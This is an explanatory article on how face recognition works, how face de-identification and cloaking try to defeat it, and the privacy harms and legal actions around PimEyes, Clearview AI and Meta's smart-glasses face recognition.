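# Face recognition, privacy and the use of face de-identification in posted video

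## How does a computer recognise a face, and what would stop it?

Face recognition is the use of software to identify a person from a picture of their face. Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland demonstrated the first successful automatic method, Eigenfaces, in 1991. For the next twenty years the technology worked well mainly on posed, evenly lit photographs. Around 2014 developers switched to deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from large numbers of examples, and the software began to work on ordinary snapshots. Phones now use face recognition to unlock, border gates to check passports, and police to identify suspects. A few websites let anyone search with a photo of a stranger.

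Face de-identification is a countermeasure to face recognition. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) defines it as changing an image or video to hide who a person is, from both software and human viewers, while keeping whatever else somebody needs from the picture usable. The first such method appeared in 1996, and the survey covers 112 of them. Someone who wants to post a video can alter the face before uploading it, so that viewers see a natural-looking speaker but a recognition system cannot identify the person. Whether that succeeds depends on how the recognition system works and who is running it.

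### From a picture to a list of numbers

Face recognition follows much the same steps at a passport gate as in a web search for a face. The first step is detection, in which a program such as RetinaFace finds each face in a picture and marks it with a box and a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The next is alignment, in which the software rotates, scales and crops the face until the landmarks sit at standard positions, so that a tilted or distant head makes less difference.

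The aligned crop passes through a neural network, which outputs a face embedding (also called a template or feature vector), a list of numbers, often 512 long. No single number corresponds to a nameable feature such as the width of the nose. Developers train the network to produce similar embeddings for photos of the same person and dissimilar ones for photos of different people. In training, the network must match each photo to the right person among many thousands. ArcFace, the recogniser that de-identification researchers use most, makes this harder by adding a fixed amount to the angle between the photo's embedding and the direction that represents the correct person. The network must then place the embedding closer to that direction than it otherwise would, so each person's embeddings group tightly together. The network also separates people outside the training set, so a system can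 recognise somebody from a single photo on file.

To compare two faces, the software compares their embeddings. A common measure is cosine similarity,

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the lists $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction and falls to around 0 when they are unrelated. The last step is a threshold. Above it the system reports a match.

The owner of the system picks the threshold. A raw score means little on its own because every developer uses a different scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial recognition software, gives two algorithms' scores for a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 scored the pair 0.41, a strong match, since fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would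 score as high. An algorithm from 2014 gave the same pair a higher score, 0.56, but failed to match them, since about one pair of strangers in 500 would score as high.

### One comparison, or ten million

Verification means checking whether two images show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Face search compares one face with a large collection, called the gallery, to find who it is. A gallery stores embeddings with whatever information came with the photos. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples that include a name with a flight number and an "unknown" seen in London on a certain date. A search can therefore link a face to a place or an event without producing a name.

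A system can make two kinds of error. The false accept rate, which NIST calls the false match rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. The miss rate is the share of true matches that the system fails to report. A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the miss rate.

Suppose the false accept rate is one in a million, which is roughly what Apple claims for Face ID. For a phone that is excellent, since a stranger who picks it up has one chance in a million of getting in. Now take the same threshold and search a gallery of ten million faces. Each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong match, so the average number of wrong matches is

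$$10{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=10.$$

A search returns about ten wrong names whether or not the right person is in the gallery. If the right person is there and scores above the threshold, the operator gets that name as well. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search returns no wrong names is $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000. To limit wrong matches to one search in a hundred, the owner would need a false accept rate near one in a billion, and a threshold that strict would also reject some correct matches.

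The sum is also more favourable than real life, because the false accept rate is an average over very different pairs of people. Grother gives the rates for one algorithm at a single threshold, set for a false accept rate of about one in 33,000. The rate was about one in 24,000 among young men from Eastern Europe and about one in 1,550 among young men from West Africa.

Operators who find a strict threshold unworkable drop it and have a person review the most similar faces instead. The software sorts the gallery by similarity and returns a fixed number of faces, such as the top eight; a candidate's place in that order is its rank. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) explains that such a list always contains somebody, even when the person being searched for is not in the gallery. The result then depends on the reviewer, and Grother rates people as far worse than software at comparing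 strangers' faces.

Recall@1 is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person as the top result. It is a suitable measure for a curious person who looks only at the first result. It does not depend on the threshold, so a system can have a high Recall@1 and still return scores too low to act on.

### How often a search finds the right person

In September 2019 NIST published error rates for police mugshot searches among 12 million people. The algorithm that most often ranked the right person first, from the Japanese company NEC, failed to do so in 0.31% of 154,549 searches when the gallery held one recent photo of each person. Once NIST set aside records with wrong names, profile views and pictures that contained no face, the miss rate fell to 0.13%, a Recall@1 of 99.87%. The size of the gallery had little effect. With several photos per person on file, NEC's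 algorithm left the right person out of the top 50 in 0.08% of searches among 640,000 people and 0.09% among 12 million. But for at least 5% of images, the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

Those numbers are seven years old, and NIST has continued testing. NIST (2021) kept the search of 12 million people with one photo each, and the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its software had come first in the latest round. Accuracy on mugshots had little room left to improve. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk from the vendor ROC, compared newer and older algorithms in NIST's verification tables. It found that mugshot accuracy was largely unchanged over three years, while errors on border photos fell by a factor of about 1.5.

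Face recognition software has improved on harder pictures. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with later photos. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when he searched with a photo of himself in sunglasses and with one where his head was turned 60 degrees. In a 2026 repeat, a full-profile photo from 2014 gave the same result. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one man's photos, but NIST's tests on video also suggest improvement.

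For people who post clips of themselves, how well face recognition works on video matters more than how well it works on mugshots. A mugshot shows a still subject facing the camera in decent light. In posted video, the speaker may be turning away, mid-word, blurred by movement and small in the frame, and the platform has usually compressed the file. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, name pose and resolution as the main obstacles, with blur and compression among the causes of poor resolution. They also compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage.

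| Footage | People in gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Television footage of celebrities | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because NIST allowed a different number of false matches for each, from one at the boarding gate to 200 in the arena. Television footage is still the hardest, since the celebrities often have their heads turned and the gallery photos are uncontrolled too. Only that row resembles published video, but a person who talks into a phone at arm's length gives the software a much better view than a celebrity filmed from the side, and probably runs a risk closer to the one at the boarding gate.

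A video contains many frames, and face recognition software can use the best of them. NIST counts a search as successful if any part of the clip returns the right person with a score above the threshold. A de-identification filter therefore has to work throughout the clip. If it fails for half a second when the speaker turns, that may be enough to identify them.

Ageing gives some protection against face recognition, mostly to the young. Grother reports searches of 1.6 million border photos with a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police. When the photo on file showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Recognition works best on people aged 30 to 60.

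### Obscure, replace or cloak

According to Grother, a face search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the gallery, the photo on file is not too old, the new picture is good enough, and nobody has manipulated it. He adds some caveats, including twins. Manipulating the picture is the easiest way for someone posting a video to break one of these conditions without spoiling the video. Security testers class this as an attack on the system called evasion, in which a person makes their own picture score low against their own record.

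The oldest way to stop recognition is to obscure the face with a blur, coarse pixels or a black box. This removes the detail the network uses to compute the embedding, and a solid box usually stops the detector from finding a face. Obscuring the face also removes much of the expression, gaze and lip movement that a speaker wants to keep.

Face replacement generates a new face with the same pose and expression. Detection and alignment still work normally, and the network produces a usable embedding of somebody else. Wei and colleagues also require that the new face not match any other real person. Otherwise, a search that would have found the speaker would return a stranger instead.

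A cloak changes the picture only slightly. Cloaking software uses a recognition model to find the small pixel changes that will move the embedding furthest, then applies them. Friends still recognise the face, but its embedding is far from those of the speaker's other photos. Wei and colleagues include such methods in their survey, although a cloak meets only half of their definition of de-identification, strictly read, because it doesn't fool human viewers. A cloak also depends heavily on the recognition model used to make it, and the attacker may be using a different one.

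### What the attacker knows

In this field, an attacker is anyone who tries to recognise the person in an altered picture, whether a police analyst or an ex-partner using a face search site. An unaware attacker runs the altered image through an ordinary recognition system, trained on normal faces, and accepts the result. If the search fails, the protection has worked against that system.

An adaptive attacker gets hold of the de-identification method used on a video, applies it to thousands of other faces whose names are known, and trains a recogniser on the altered faces labelled with those names. Blurring, for example, is a fixed operation, and two different faces generally give two different blurs. A recogniser trained only on sharp faces may handle blurred ones badly, but one trained on blurred faces can pick up whatever differences remain. When this works, the attacker can link an altered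 face back to the person it came from, which is called re-identification.

Security engineers routinely design for the adaptive attacker, following a rule from military cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, argued in *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a cipher must stay safe even after the enemy has captured the equipment and learned how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should need protecting. Many people have to know a method to use it, so it eventually leaks, and replacing a whole system is slow and expensive, while changing a key is easy. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

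The rule fits de-identification tools closely. An attacker can install any filter that the public can, researchers often publish their code, and anyone can see from the picture that a blur was used. Most filters have no key. The closest equivalent is a random choice, such as a new invented face for every video, and even that helps only if the attacker cannot recover it from the result. So the protection has to come from actually removing information about the face, or from a secret that the attacker cannot guess, because the attacker may learn the method.

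Protection from face recognition can fail years after a video is posted, since anyone can save the video and search it again with better software. Algorithms from 2014 failed to match the two Lennon photographs, but those of a decade later matched them easily. In 2019, NIST concluded that police searches that had once found nobody might now succeed, so investigators could reopen unsolved cases.

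## What privacy do people lose when anyone can search by face?

Facebook brought face recognition to ordinary people with photo tagging in 2010, according to AI Business' *Facebook to shut down primary facial recognition system* (2021). When someone uploaded a picture, the software compared the faces in it with embeddings of Facebook users' faces and suggested names to tag. It could also alert people when they appeared in pictures that others had posted. By 2021 more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, and the company held embeddings of more than a billion people.

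In November 2021 Meta, Facebook's newly renamed parent company, announced that it would end the system and delete the embeddings. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, attributed the decision to growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues that Meta stopped only after facing legal and financial consequences, including a $650 million settlement in Illinois. Whatever its motive, Meta could end photo tagging with a single decision because it owned both the software and the gallery.

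### A search engine for faces

No single decision could do the same for the open web, where PimEyes gets its pictures. Two programmers founded the site in Poland in 2017. A user uploads a photo of a face and gets back photos of similar faces, with links to the pages where they appear. According to CNN's *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*, the site shows a few small, pixelated results for free and charges for the full service. Michigan Public (2023) reported that TikTok videos with millions of views showed people combining PimEyes with other search tools to name strangers, including a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert.

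PimEyes's collection has grown quickly. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, put it at more than 900 million faces in an early article, *Face recognition for the masses*. By July 2025 it held 3.5 billion image indexes, according to *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025), Biometric Update's interview with PimEyes director Giorgi Gobronidze. DeepLearning.AI noted that images from Instagram, Twitter and YouTube had appeared in PimEyes's results, although PimEyes claims to leave out social media sites.

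Gobronidze says that PimEyes aims to find web pages and does not identify people. The distinction makes little difference, because the page often gives the person's name in a caption or staff directory. The New York Times tested the site on its own journalists. According to IAPP's *Paid face search engine finds photos from across the internet*, the matches were mostly correct, even with sunglasses, a mask or a face turned from the camera. Journalists probably have more photos online than most people, so the test may overstate how well the site works for others.

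PimEyes also denies that it matches biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that single out a person. Gobronidze describes "photographic indexes" built from geometric shapes, colour profiles, contrast, saturation and focal length. The denial matters because many places give biometric data special legal protection, but it is hard to believe. Colour and contrast are properties of a picture, and they change whenever the person steps into another room. British detectives found Richard Burrows, a child abuser who had evaded them for more than 27 years, by uploading his mugshot to PimEyes. The site returned a photo of his retirement celebration in Thailand, and his face was the useful thing the two pictures had in common. The company's own description, on Biometric Update's PimEyes page, also mentions "face recognition search technologies".

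Searching billions of photos by face would probably take much less energy than a small city uses, although Gobronidze also claims that processing the biometric data of billions of people would take that much. An embedding of 512 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up about two kilobytes, so embeddings for 3.5 billion photos would take up about seven terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Comparing a new face with all of them takes about 1.8 trillion multiplications, which a handful of servers could do in a few seconds. Computing the embeddings takes more computation, but the company would have to do that only once for each photo.

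People can ask PimEyes to leave them out of its results. The company needs only a photo's address to delete it, but to keep a person out of future results it must recognise that person in every new photo it collects. An opt-out also leaves the original photos on the web for other face searches to find, and it helps only people who have heard of the site. Bellingcat, a collective of online investigators, warns in its guide to PimEyes that the same search can return new results later, so finding no photos today doesn't guarantee that none will appear in future.

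PimEyes also sends takedown requests to the sites that host the photos, but its figures for these are inconsistent. Gobronidze reported about 390 deletion requests a day, or roughly 70,000 in half a year, and also 582,000 requests handled in the first half of 2025. At least one of those numbers must be wrong or count something different, so the 58% success rate he gave with them is not much use.

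People who post clips have more reason to worry about the video search that PimEyes announced in July 2025, which would look for faces in billions of online videos. Gobronidze expected to launch it within three months. In May 2026, the *video search* topic page on the trade site Biometric Update still listed only the announcement, which is weak evidence that the launch was delayed. How well the tool works is unknown.

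### From a website to a pair of glasses

To identify a stranger with PimEyes alone, a user needs a photo of them and some time to read the results. In 2024 two Harvard students removed most of that effort by connecting Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a camera in the frame, to face search and public databases. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) recounts that the students identified strangers in public and found their names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses. In several cases they approached the person and confirmed the details in conversation. Biometric Update reports that it took under two minutes to get from a face to personal details.

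The students wanted to warn people about the risk. Their demonstration showed that two people could do this with consumer products, including glasses that cost only about $250. It did not establish how often the method fails, because it involved only a handful of conversations and successes are more likely to be shown than failures. In the month after the news, PimEyes received 53 enquiries about connecting other software directly to its search engine, compared with seven in the whole previous year. Gobronidze said the episode had realised his worst fears.

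Meta was working on something similar. In February 2026 the New York Times reported on internal plans for face recognition in the company's glasses, including a memo that suggested launching "during a dynamic political environment", when critics would be busy with other things. On 4 June WIRED reported that the code was already on customers' phones, although Meta had not switched the feature on. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) summarises the findings. Since January, the Meta AI app, which people use with the glasses and have downloaded more than 50 million times, had contained three models that together could detect a face, convert it to an embedding and compare it with others stored on the phone. Meta called the system NameTag internally, but by May the app contained text that called it "Connections" and invited users to "remember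 the people you met".

The EFF confirmed the report through static analysis of the app, which means reading its code without running it. It found that the system stored each face as 2,048 numbers and would compare every new face in view with those in the user's database. Code analysis gives good evidence of what a program can do, but little evidence of what the company intends. Another researcher added a face to the database by hand, and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view.

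The source of the stored faces matters more than any of this. NameTag would be a memory aid with some privacy problems if the gallery held only people the wearer had met and saved, but the glasses could name strangers if Meta filled it from Facebook and Instagram profiles. Meta's spokesman said that the company was "not building a central face database". But according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, WIRED found that the database on the phone was set up to receive updates from Meta. The code is consistent with either source of faces.

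Meta first replied that the code was "merely evidence" of exploration and that nothing had shipped to consumers. In fact, the models were already on customers' phones, although no customer could use the feature. The next day, 5 June, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition code, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company had made no final decision on "what to do here, if anything." Meta also denied that the timing had anything to do with the report, according to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). The company would not tell WIRED whether NameTag would return or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

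In September two parents in Illinois and California sued on behalf of their children, alleging that Meta had used children's Facebook and Instagram photos for NameTag and to train image generators. Meta calls the case "without merit". So far, the case is evidence only of what the parents' lawyers believe they can prove. If it goes ahead, the court could order Meta to hand over documents, which could establish where the faces came from. Press statements and the code can't establish that.

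Glasses with cameras are becoming common. Collins cites sales of more than seven million Meta pairs in 2025, and Komando (2026), in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*, expects Samsung's to reach American shops in mid-December. Mangalam (2026), in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*, reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta again in October. They called its glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" and gave the company until 25 November to answer.

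Google has been more cautious. It designed its glasses to redact bystanders' faces before its Gemini assistant processes an image, according to *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google's app store also bans apps that use the glasses' camera to identify faces in real time. Pogorelec treats the redaction as a design intention that buyers should test for themselves. The redaction also applies only to images the wearer asks Gemini about, so someone who takes an ordinary photo with the glasses could still upload it to a face search site. A light on the frame is supposed to warn people that the camera is recording, but Horne notes that hobbyists have learned to disable the one on Meta's Ray-Bans.

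### What people lose

The most general loss is anonymity in public. Passengers on a train could always see a woman sitting near them, but hardly any could have found out who she was. EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026) reports that more than 70 advocacy groups warned Meta about the loss of this "practical anonymity" and named abuse victims, immigrants, LGBTQ+ people, protesters and workers among those who rely on it. In a letter to Meta that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in March, three senators pointed out that someone wearing smart glasses passes hundreds or thousands of people in a day. Those people have no practical way to refuse a search of their faces, or even to know about it.

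Stalking is a narrower but worse harm. A woman could leave a violent partner, move to another city and change her name, but he would still have good photos of her. If her new employer put a team picture on its website, a face search could lead him to it, even if he didn't know her new name. This example is hypothetical, but PimEyes does this kind of search for its ordinary customers.

It is much harder to say how often this misuse happens. By June 2025 PimEyes had blocked more than 150 accounts for breaking its rules, after checking for suspicious search patterns. By the company's own account, then, some misuse occurred, but its checks probably miss stalkers, who may search for only one person, once. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, has accused the site of enabling stalking and of processing biometric data unlawfully. The UK regulator opened a case in 2022 and later dropped it.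 A German state regulator began proceedings in 2021 and told Biometric Update in 2025 that they were on hold. Neither case has proved the accusations or cleared the company.

Face search also links old and intimate pictures to a name. An uncaptioned photo on a forgotten blog or a pornography site used to be almost impossible to find unless someone already knew where it was. Now someone can find it by searching with a headshot from a work profile. Bellingcat's guide warns that adult content may appear in PimEyes results unless the user turns on a filter. A recruiter or a first date could come across a picture that an ex posted without permission, possibly without the knowledge of the person in it.

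In their letter, the senators also warn of chilled speech, where people keep quiet or stay at home because they expect someone to identify them. They note that federal agencies already use face recognition on people at lawful protests and argue that glasses would spread the practice. This prediction is plausible, but the letter includes no measurement of how many people would change their behavior. Someone who talks on camera about an illness, a boss or a government without giving a name has an obvious reason to hesitate. There is concern for officials too. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has accused PimEyes of helping people dox immigration agents, that is, publish their identities and private details. Biometric Update covered the company's response.

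Wrong matches harm people who were never the target, and a gallery this large makes them likely. Even at a false accept rate of one in a billion, each search through 3.5 billion photos would produce three or four wrong matches, and Gobronidze concedes that the site cannot be fully accurate. Any match for someone with no photos online is a lookalike. Because of these errors, the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) tells reporters to verify and cross-check every result. Amateurs on TikTok have no editor to require these checks, and when they pick the wrong person, that person receives the angry messages.

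### What face search is good for

The Burrows case is the strongest that defenders of face search can point to. He was convicted in 2025, and without the photo from Thailand he might still be free. In 2024 Bellingcat found Daniela Klette, a fugitive member of the German terrorist group Red Army Faction, in pictures from capoeira dance events in Berlin. GIJN lists cases in which face recognition exposed a Russian propaganda video, helped unmask the people behind a Venezuelan fake news site, and identified separatists linked to the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine.

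Face search can also help victims of image abuse. Someone whose ex has posted intimate pictures needs to find them before asking websites to take them down, and a face search can find copies with no name attached. PimEyes works with charities that fight revenge porn and human trafficking, according to Gobronidze. Biometric Update independently confirmed two of these partnerships, but that doesn't show how many images the charities have found or removed.

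Facebook's automatic image descriptions for blind people used to include names in about 4% of photos. After Facebook stopped recognising faces, the descriptions could still give the number of people in a picture but not their names. Pesenti called this a difficult trade-off, and the three senators who criticised NameTag also acknowledged that face recognition may offer blind users real benefits.

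These benefits do not all depend on letting anyone search for anyone. A blind user mostly wants to know which friend is in a photo, and a small gallery of friends who have agreed to be included would be enough. A victim looking for her own pictures could prove that the face is hers before the search runs, whereas PimEyes asks users only to confirm that they are adults with a legal right to search. Police could use a restricted service that records each search, and such a service would have been enough to find Burrows.

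Journalism is hard to write rules for, because reporters need to identify people who would never consent, and anyone can claim to be a reporter. A rule that let Bellingcat look for Klette but stopped a violent ex-partner from searching would depend on the searcher's motive, which a website cannot check. The Burrows and Klette searches support arguments both for and against face search. Both fugitives had strong reasons to hide and had done so for decades, yet pictures from a party and a dance event were enough to find them. People hiding from someone dangerous can be found the same way, and they usually have less experience of hiding.

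## Why would someone alter their own video before posting it?

Some people want strangers to watch their videos without learning their names. A patient, for example, might describe an illness on camera because viewers can see pain or relief in a face. In *Live Face De-Identification in Video*, Gafni, Wolf and Taigman (2019) built a filter that gives such a speaker a new face with the same expressions. They suggested that someone could use it to leave a natural-looking video message in a public forum, and that it would "presumably" stop recognition software from identifying the speaker. The three worked at Facebook and Tel Aviv University while Facebook was still running face recognition on users' photos.

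Their paper gives the motive for the filter only a couple of sentences. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who can watch a public video can copy it and search for the speaker's face.
2. The law acts against face search late, and unevenly from place to place.
3. Opt-outs come after a company has already indexed the face.
4. Protections that a platform or camera maker provides last only as long as the company keeps them.
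5. An alteration that the speaker makes before posting goes wherever the file goes.
6. So a speaker who wants strangers to see their expressions without learning their name should alter the face before posting.

Altering a video before posting it makes sense only if the filter works, which is uncertain. Even a perfect filter would be unnecessary if a law, an opt-out form or a platform setting gave the same protection.

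### Copying

The American company Clearview AI shows that public posts are open to copying. Hamilton (2026) describes its business in *In re*, an opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. Clearview scrapes photographs from public websites, including social media, which means that its programs copy them automatically and in bulk. It then computes an embedding for each face, and a search works much as it does on PimEyes. The results link to pages that may reveal the person's name, relationships, politics or religion. The people who sued Clearview did not accuse it of hacking or of tricking anyone, since it needed only public pages.

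The argument for altering a face applies to people who need strangers to watch their videos. A parent who wants the grandparents to see a baby's first steps can send them the clip privately, and a scraper won't find it unless one of them reposts it. This is easier than running a filter and keeps the real face in the family video.

### The law in Europe

The EU's AI Act has banned the scraping of faces for recognition databases since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Somebody must sell, put into service or use an AI system; the system must create or expand a face recognition database; it must do so by untargeted scraping, which means collecting as much as possible without looking for anyone in particular; and the images must come from the internet or CCTV. The ban has no exception for police.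 Under the European Commission's guidelines, posting a picture on social media does not count as consent to its use in such a database.

The ban does not cover scraping that uses no AI, or the collection of pictures of particular people. More seriously, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban covers building or expanding a database but does not seem to cover using one scraped earlier. Customers could therefore keep searching an old gallery without breaking this rule. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the ban in place.

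Nobody yet knows how well regulators will enforce it. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a volunteer-style reference that deserves some caution, recorded no formal enforcement of the Act's bans by April 2026. National authorities gained their powers to investigate and fine only in August.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has been tested for much longer. It treats biometric data as a special category, so a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process it to identify people. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

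Regulators have used the GDPR and similar laws against Clearview many times. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists most of the European decisions, and the table adds the Dutch fine and a Canadian case.

| Place | Decision against Clearview | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 2021: order to stop collecting residents' faces and delete them | Court of Appeal upheld the order in February 2026 |
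| Italy | February 2022: €20 million fine and deletion order | Fine unpaid and data still held in April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | May 2022: £7.5 million fine and enforcement notice | Clearview still contesting it in October 2026 |
| Greece | July 2022: €20 million fine and deletion order | Fine unpaid in April 2025 |
| France | October 2022: €20 million fine; May 2023: €5.2 million more for ignoring an earlier order | Fines unpaid in April 2025 |
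| Austria | May 2023: regulator ruled the processing illegal | Criminal complaint in October 2025 |
| Netherlands | September 2024: €30.5 million fine | Fine unpaid in April 2025 |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million. The Greek investigative outlet Solomon (2025) found that the company had paid none of this and apparently had not deleted Europeans' data. Clearview has no office in the EU that regulators could raid and no accounts there that they could easily seize. An Italian official complained in Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* that no international convention exists for collecting such fines. His remaining hope was that an American judge might order Clearview to cooperate once US authorities had formally notified it.

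Regulators and campaigners are therefore targeting the people who run Clearview AI. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint that could expose executives to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The chair of the Dutch regulator had already said that it would investigate whether it could fine managers personally, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. These threats may not much worry executives who never visit Europe.

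Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought back in court. A first tribunal ruled that its work fell outside UK data protection law. *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement from the ICO, the UK's data regulator, reports that a higher tribunal reversed this in October 2025. The higher tribunal held that the company's processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that selling to foreign police does not exempt a company from the law. Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, where a three-day hearing began on 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's arguments that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. If the second claim is true, an enforceable deletion order would do far more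 than the fines have. More than four years after the original notice, the courts were still deciding whether the regulator had any power over the company.

Regulators have done less to stop PimEyes, a face search site open to the public. In a case separate from those in Britain and elsewhere in Germany, someone complained about it to Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2020. PPC Land's *noyb sues Hamburg DPA as PimEyes keeps scanning faces unhindered* reports that the authority took until November 2025 to conclude that the site was acting unlawfully. The authority then only sent an "information letter", saying that PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not reply to inquiries. The site's director had given the trade press a long interview a few months earlier. PimEyes had previously claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize.

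In April 2026 noyb sued the Hamburg authority to make it act. Noyb argues that the authority could freeze the company's European funds, order hosting firms in the EU to delete the data, or pursue the managing director. These ideas are sensible, and the hosting firms look like the easiest target because they cannot quickly move out of the EU. For now, people in Hamburg can still pay to use the service, although the city's regulator considers it illegal.

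### The law in Illinois

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR, but Illinois has had a Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) since 2008. A company must get a person's written consent before it collects their face geometry, and anyone whose rights the company violates can sue without waiting for a regulator. A careless violation can cost $1,000 and a reckless or deliberate one $5,000, which adds up quickly over millions of users. Besides Facebook's $650 million, Hamilton lists settlements of $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025) reports that the court let shoppers in Illinois sue Amazon as a group over a tool that shows how products would look on their faces.

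Clearview settled a BIPA case with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in May 2022. It agreed to a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and to set up an opt-out for Illinois residents. Its customers have all been government agencies and their contractors since then, if not earlier.

A second settlement, for everyone in the United States whose face is in the database, achieved little. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers accepted the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, or 17% of its revenue over a set period. At a valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $51.75 million, or 52 cents each if split evenly among 100 million people. The actual split was ten shares for each person in Illinois, five for each person in California, New York and Virginia, and one for everybody else. Clearview did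 not have to change its business.

All eight original class representatives refused the deal, and the lawyers replaced them. Public Citizen, a consumer group that took the objectors' case to appeal, argued that the settlement made people endorse the activity they were suing over, because their payout would grow with Clearview's success. In July 2026 the court threw out the settlement because nobody in the negotiations had represented people outside the four favoured states. It did not accept that a fair deal had to stop the scraping. Hamilton wrote that the nationwide claim was speculative, partly because Clearview had collected only pictures that were already public.

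This supports a modest version of the premise about law. BIPA works well against companies with money and American users, and it probably did more than anything else to end Facebook's photo tagging. It also made Clearview give up its private customers, which helps someone afraid of an ex-partner but not someone afraid of the government. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs used the software for months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. Cushing and Masnick, of the blog Techdirt, summarise a leaked document on US immigration enforcement that lists face recognition apps among the tools available to officials across the agency.

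### Opt-outs

Opting out covers future videos as well as those already indexed, provided that the company keeps its word. But each opt-out binds only one company, and Clearview offers one only where a law pushes it to. By July 2026 it had extended its Illinois opt-out programme to states including California and Virginia, but not to New York, where the state senate had passed a biometric privacy bill only in June.

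A company can also ignore the request, as PimEyes did with the person who complained in Hamburg. Clearview had already collected people's photos by January 2020, when a New York Times exposé gave most of them their first chance to object. Any company quietly scraping video now would likewise have people's footage before most of them could object.

### Platforms and cameras

A platform could protect its users well, for example by blocking scrapers and refusing to compute embeddings, but users cannot make it do so. Meta deleted its users' embeddings in 2021, and less than five years later it was shipping the NameTag code to customers' phones. According to a WIRED report cited in SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), the software was built to crop and store faces it could not match, for later processing. So the system could have kept a record of people who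 had never used a Meta product.

Google's redaction of bystanders' faces is a better example of a recording device protecting people. Stinson (2026) reports in *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public* that the glasses go on sale on 10 December and that the camera is meant to switch off if something covers the recording light.

The big advantage of blurring on the device over anything a speaker can do is that it protects passers-by without their having to know about it or install an app. But the redaction does not cover ordinary photos, and the light may not do much to warn people about those. eWeek's *Google's Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* cites a 2025 study in which participants rated purely visual signals as not very useful for distracted or visually limited bystanders, although the study included only an eight-person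 focus group and a separate seven-person evaluation. eWeek also stresses that the tamper detection has only been announced so far.

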